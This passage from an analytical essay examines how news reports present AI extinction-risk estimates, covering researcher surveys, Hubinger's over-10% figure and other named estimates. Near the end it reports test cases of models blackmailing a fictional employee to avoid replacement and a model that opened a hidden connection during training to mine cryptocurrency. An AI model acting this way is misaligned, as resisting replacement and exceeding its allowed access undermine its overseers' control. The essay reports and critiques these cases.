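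Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Digital Journal, 7 November 2026) that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The story's headline and summary give no sample size or response rate, so they don't show how far the result applies beyond the people who answered. The summary also combines two very different policies, which means someone who wants companies to take an extra year for safety tests would be counted with someone who wants them to stop for good.

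Even a well-run survey with this result would not confirm the claim. Researchers may want slower development because of job losses, cyberattacks or the concentration of power. Those who do fear extinction may still oppose a slowdown because a less careful competitor could take the lead.

O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, by Bao and colleagues (2025), that helps explain why these results seem to conflict. In that survey, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Someone with that view could truthfully answer in one survey that AI will do more good than harm, in another that catastrophe deserves attention, and in a third that its probability is 10%.

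### Hubinger's estimate

The 10% figure that dominated the news in September 2026 came from one person, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. Early that month Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that his own estimate of the probability was above 10% "within the next decade". Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

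Hubinger gave a deadline of about 2036, and the other man gave about 2030. Shendruk gave 2030 as Hubinger's date, possibly because many people read the posts together.

Other details disappeared as the estimate spread. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), drawing on BBC coverage, reported that Hubinger had called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about systems that might soon improve themselves. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, omits the deadline and the distinction between current and future AI. It also joins the 10% to the word "could", which came from a different sentence of his post. A 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is, strictly, a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will. Axios weakened the estimate much more in an explainer that described the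 researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance".

At least one reporter connected Hubinger's number with the 2022 survey. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, a Fortune story of 9 September, Nolan (2026) wrote that the typical respondent had put a 5% chance on AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe outcomes. The figure rose to 10% for a loss of control, and Nolan called that figure "close to the one Hubinger cited".

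This is one of the most accurate news reports of the 2022 survey. Nolan names the survey and its year, gives both medians with the right causes and makes clear that the event was broader than extinction. The story leaves out the number of answers, and the word "rising" may suggest that the same people raised their estimates, when different people answered the two questions. A larger round of the survey was available, but its medians were the same.

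The comparison with Hubinger is less sound. He was estimating the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, whereas the survey question included disempowerment and had no time limit. The 2023 question with a 100-year limit had a median of 5%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.5% a decade, or about a twentieth of Hubinger's estimate. A 10% risk in every decade would add up to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, over a century. This is not Hubinger's forecast for the century, since he may well expect the danger to peak when much more capable systems arrive, but it shows that his 10% is far more alarming than the survey's.

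### One person's number and a group's median

News reports more often set Hubinger's estimate beside those of other well-known people. The table adds the 2022 median for comparison.

| Source of the estimate | Probability | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 ESPAI, control question | Median 10% | Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
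| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 10–20% | Human extinction | Three decades |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | About 20% | "Doom" | Not given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not given |

Hinton's deadline comes from Fortune (2026). Nanda's estimate comes from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, which quotes him calling the figure "ridiculously high".

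These similar numbers refer to different events. Amodei's phrase could cover a lasting dictatorship or a devastating war. Fortune adds in brackets that "our existence" is what would go badly, which pushes his estimate towards extinction. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, similarly links Paul Christiano, the co-founder of AI Impacts, to extinction. Christiano had warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is closer to disempowerment. Axios quotes him as adding that "most people could die" in that case, which is still short of extinction.

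A survey median also differs from a named person's estimate because it describes a group. It can support a statement about half of researchers if the respondents resemble the researchers who didn't respond. Estimates of 10% or more from five prominent people can't support such a statement, however well informed those people are, because reporters chose them for their prominence and striking views. People who decline to give a number seldom appear in lists of such estimates. Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive, told Fortune only that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be guessing. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, offers no percentage but considers AI doom much less likely than nuclear war, according to Axios.

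A named estimate has the advantage that others can question the person who made it. They can ask Hubinger, who works on the problem every day, what he expects to go wrong and what would change his mind. The ESPAI respondents can't be questioned this way because they are anonymous, and most of them had thought much less about the problem. But even experts lack the data to calculate the probability of extinction. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports, and he was including himself.

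Several of the September posts also made claims about what groups of people believe. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "AI developers" believe it could cause extinction. Marks added that more senior employees are more concerned. ESPAI found no such pattern among conference authors, and those with twenty or more years in the field were somewhat less worried than average. Marks's claim and the survey result could both be right, since senior staff at a company founded over fears about AI are not typical researchers.

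These statements give neither a share of people nor a threshold, so nobody can check them as Weiss-Blatt checked the 2022 claim. Nolan also mentions a letter from July in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for ways to slow automated AI development. Nobody can check it that way either, because the signatures show how many people agree with the letter but not what share of their colleagues do.

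Shortform's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, a summary of a podcast, mentions internal polling at companies like Anthropic in which up to 20% of technical staff saw a 10–20% chance of human extinction. This possible successor to the claim also combines a share of people with a probability, the two percentages that confused people in 2023. The evidence is weak because it is second-hand and readers have no questionnaire or dataset to check it against. Even if the figure is accurate, 20% is a much smaller share than half.

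The aeroplane analogy has changed along with the estimates. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. This fits Hubinger better than the 2023 version fitted the survey, because the speaker works on safety at the company that builds the product, and the danger lies in a future model rather than the plane about to take off.

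### What Harris and Raskin cite now

Tristan Harris still argues that AI could escape human control, but he now mainly cites examples of how AI systems have behaved. In a podcast interview with the writer Sam Harris, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in April, he describes a test in which models from several companies blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced, and a model at Alibaba that opened a hidden connection to the outside world during training and began to mine cryptocurrency. When he recalls how he and Raskin prepared *The AI Dilemma*, he mentions interviews with the "top 100 people in AI" but not the survey behind the talk's best-known sentence.

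He has moved from describing what researchers believe to describing what chief executives believe. The Singju Post's (2025) introduction to a November 2025 interview features his warning that a few company heads privately accept serious risks of extinction. In the 2026 interview, he names Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and says that "they actually all believe it could wipe out humanity". This is harder to check than the 2022 claim because it depends on private beliefs and gives no probability. Raskin's emphasis also seems to have changed. The introduction to his 2026 interview, Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, highlights the incentives that push companies to race.

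The producers of *The AI Doc*, a film that opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026, decided to make it after watching the talk *The AI Dilemma*, according to *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt's review in Techdirt. She discusses three claims in the film that she considers false or misleading, about blackmail by AI, the regulation of AI and the water use of data centres, but not the 10% figure. She had attacked that figure in 2023 and would probably have noticed it, so the film is unlikely to feature it prominently, though it may mention it in passing.

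Weiss-Blatt's objection to the blackmail story closely resembles the objections to the 10% figure. In the film, Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, says that the model learned to blackmail "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that Anthropic's researchers put the model under strong pressure and went through hundreds of prompts before they got that result. In the podcast, Tristan Harris tells the story more carefully. He explains that the company was simulated, mentions the complaint that researchers coaxed the model, and adds that Anthropic later trained a model that rarely resorted to blackmail.
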